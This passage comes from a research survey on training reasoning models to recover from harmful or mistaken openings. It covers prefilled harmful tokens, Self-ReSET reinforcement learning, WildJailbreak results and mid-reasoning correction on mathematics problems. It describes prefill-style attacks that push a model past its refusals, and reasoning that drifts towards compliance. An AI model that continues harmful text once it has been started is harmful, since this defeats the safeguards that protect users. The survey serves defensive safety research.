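suppression = log p(token) before training − log p(token) after training

Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the value averaged 3.3 with random order and 9.0 with the ordered training. The scale is in natural logarithms, so 3.3 means a token is about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 means it is about 8,000 times less likely. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at or near zero.

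To recover, a model has to suppress the harmful continuation and write something else instead. The models still failed 15% to 29% of the time, so suppression often wasn't enough. But the result weakens the case that models can only learn to recover by imitating recoveries, because these models' training included no answers that changed course and so gave them no wording to copy.

### Learning from the model's own bad starts

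When the bad openings used in training are written for the model, it learns to recover from mistakes that may not be the ones it makes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues found that skills learned on inserted errors carried over poorly to errors the model made itself. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a form of reinforcement learning that uses only harmful reasoning the model has produced itself.

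The model writes reasoning and an answer for each training request, while a separate safety model labels every token of the reasoning as safe or unsafe. If two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe, the program cuts the reasoning at the first one and stores the text before it with the request. The model later has to continue from these openings. The store has a fixed size and drops its oldest entries, so the openings stay current as the model's mistakes change.

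The reward depends only on the final answer:

| Request | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1 |
| Harmless | Safe, and not a refusal | 1 |
| Either | Anything else | 0 |

The model has to find its own way to recover because no one writes a correction for it to copy, and training makes whatever wording leads to a safe answer more common. The training set had 1,500 harmful requests and 1,500 harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would get only half of the available reward.

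For each model, the next table gives the share of safe answers to disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection, and the share of harmless requests with alarming wording that the model answered. STAR-1 fine-tunes a model on examples of safe reasoning. Plain reinforcement learning uses the same rewards without the stored openings. RECAP, the method from *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, uses a fixed set of harmful openings.

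| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% / 91.2% | 48.8% / 96.4% | 56.0% / 98.8% |
| STAR-1 | 75.0% / 73.6% | 84.0% / 85.2% | 75.0% / 87.6% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 70.5% / 95.2% | 87.8% / 91.2% | 82.8% / 98.5% |
| RECAP | 74.9% / 94.0% | 93.0% / 94.4% | 80.2% / 96.2% |
| *Self-ReSET* | 91.3% / 96.4% | 94.6% / 98.4% | 95.1% / 96.4% |

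STAR-1 is the clearest example of the danger of over-refusal. It made the first model much safer, but that model also refused more than a quarter of harmless requests. Self-ReSET made all three models safer while keeping them about as willing to help as before, so it can't have worked by making them refuse more of everything. Its advantage over fixed openings was large in two models and small in the third. Mathematics scores stayed about the same.

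Zhang and colleagues also counted how often the final answer was safe after the reasoning had turned unsafe. Their models recovered more often than the others, and the rate stayed fairly steady as the unsafe opening got longer, whereas *Any-Depth Alignment* found a decline. The rate may have stayed steady because the model's own mistakes occur at all depths and so provide practice at all of them. However, the safety model that chose the training openings also decided which reasoning counted as unsafe in the test, so the trained models may have become especially good at recovering from the kinds of unsafe reasoning it can detect.

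A harder test used reasoning that moves towards compliance by gradually making the request seem less serious. Without training, the two DeepSeek models never recovered. After Self-ReSET, they recovered in 23.5% and 37% of cases, compared with at most 10.5% for any other method. This is a considerable gain on unfamiliar material, but the models still failed most of the time.

### When it is too late to turn back

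Reasoning models have had a great deal of practice at correcting themselves, but they still get stuck. In October 2026, Jeon and colleagues cut off Qwen3-4B's failed solutions at successively later points and had the model, with reasoning turned on, continue from each. The problems came from that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. In the solutions they show, many continuations from the early cuts reached the right answer, but after some point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

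Part of the drop may be due to the length limit rather than commitment to a mistake. The retained text and the continuation together had to fit within the original limit, so a late cut left less room to start again. The model may sometimes have started to correct the mistake but run out of tokens.

The researchers then inserted various texts at the cuts. "Wait", "Hmm", and an instruction to solve the problem another way all did about as well as "turtle" or no added text. The same words helped substantially when they came in a new message from the user.

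By contrast, "Wait" corrected most errors in the ordinary models in *Self-Correction Bench*. A likely reason for the difference is that reasoning models write "wait" so often that one more is weak evidence of an error. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, the model is stuck in a loop of checking its work. It returns to the loop after the inserted instruction, but reaches the right answer when the instruction comes from the user. So a model with extensive practice in correction can keep writing words of doubt without changing course, which is close to what critics of recovery training suspect.

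The errors were still often recoverable. The researchers trained one small program to pick out solutions that were probably wrong and another to choose where to cut them. The second program was trained using only whether the new answers were right. After the cut, the model received the message "Resolve this concisely." and continued. Across four reasoning models and six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3%, with no change to the models.

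Some of this gain comes from finishing within the length limit, since the message includes a request for brevity and the model with the most truncated solutions gained the most. When the researchers doubled the limit, the method's lead over the best alternative shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9. The method still added 6.1 points when they applied it to models that had received further reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the extra training had left some errors that the models could fix with outside help.

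### From hidden working to the visible answer

A model that corrects itself in its hidden reasoning may not do so in its answer, even though the same network writes both. The clearest evidence comes from the Qwen3 models, each trained to work both with and without a reasoning stage. In *Self-Correction Bench*, four of these models reached the right answer after errors in their own turn 84% to 89% of the time with reasoning on, but only 4.5% to 32.8% of the time with it off. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised all four to at least 79%. The models could therefore recover in both modes, but training had led them to do so unprompted mainly when reasoning was on.

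This suggests that correction habits learned in reasoning don't automatically carry over to answers written without it. It doesn't show what happens when an answer follows hidden reasoning, as it does in most current assistants. The right answer may then already be in the prefix. If a model's reasoning ends with "Canberra" and its visible answer begins "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the model can check the sentence against its reasoning. An experiment could test this by letting the model finish its reasoning, inserting an error into the visible answer and measuring how soon the model corrects it.

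Self-ReSET also gives models no practice at stopping once the visible answer has become harmful, which is the case that the training by Qi and colleagues addresses. Its models correct unsafe reasoning before they answer, and the reward does not depend on what that reasoning contained. This protects a user who sees only the answer.

Most of this research used open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, well below the best current ones. The most capable model in *Any-Depth Alignment* is Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025. The paper describes it as having strong protection deep into an answer, but it too mostly stopped refusing within 100 harmful tokens. Newer Claude models do not accept prefilled answers, which blocks this attack but also makes it harder for outside researchers to find out whether the models have become any better at reversing course.

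Anthropic's documents for 2026 models offer only indirect evidence. The guide that reports more visible corrections from Claude Opus 5 doesn't state what share of them were justified or came mid-sentence. The recoveries from answer thrashing described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview happened during training, not in conversations with users.

A model can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the triangle problem. Training it on examples of self-correction wouldn't have stopped it from answering 48 while training still rewarded that answer. The developers would first have had to correct the answer in their training data.
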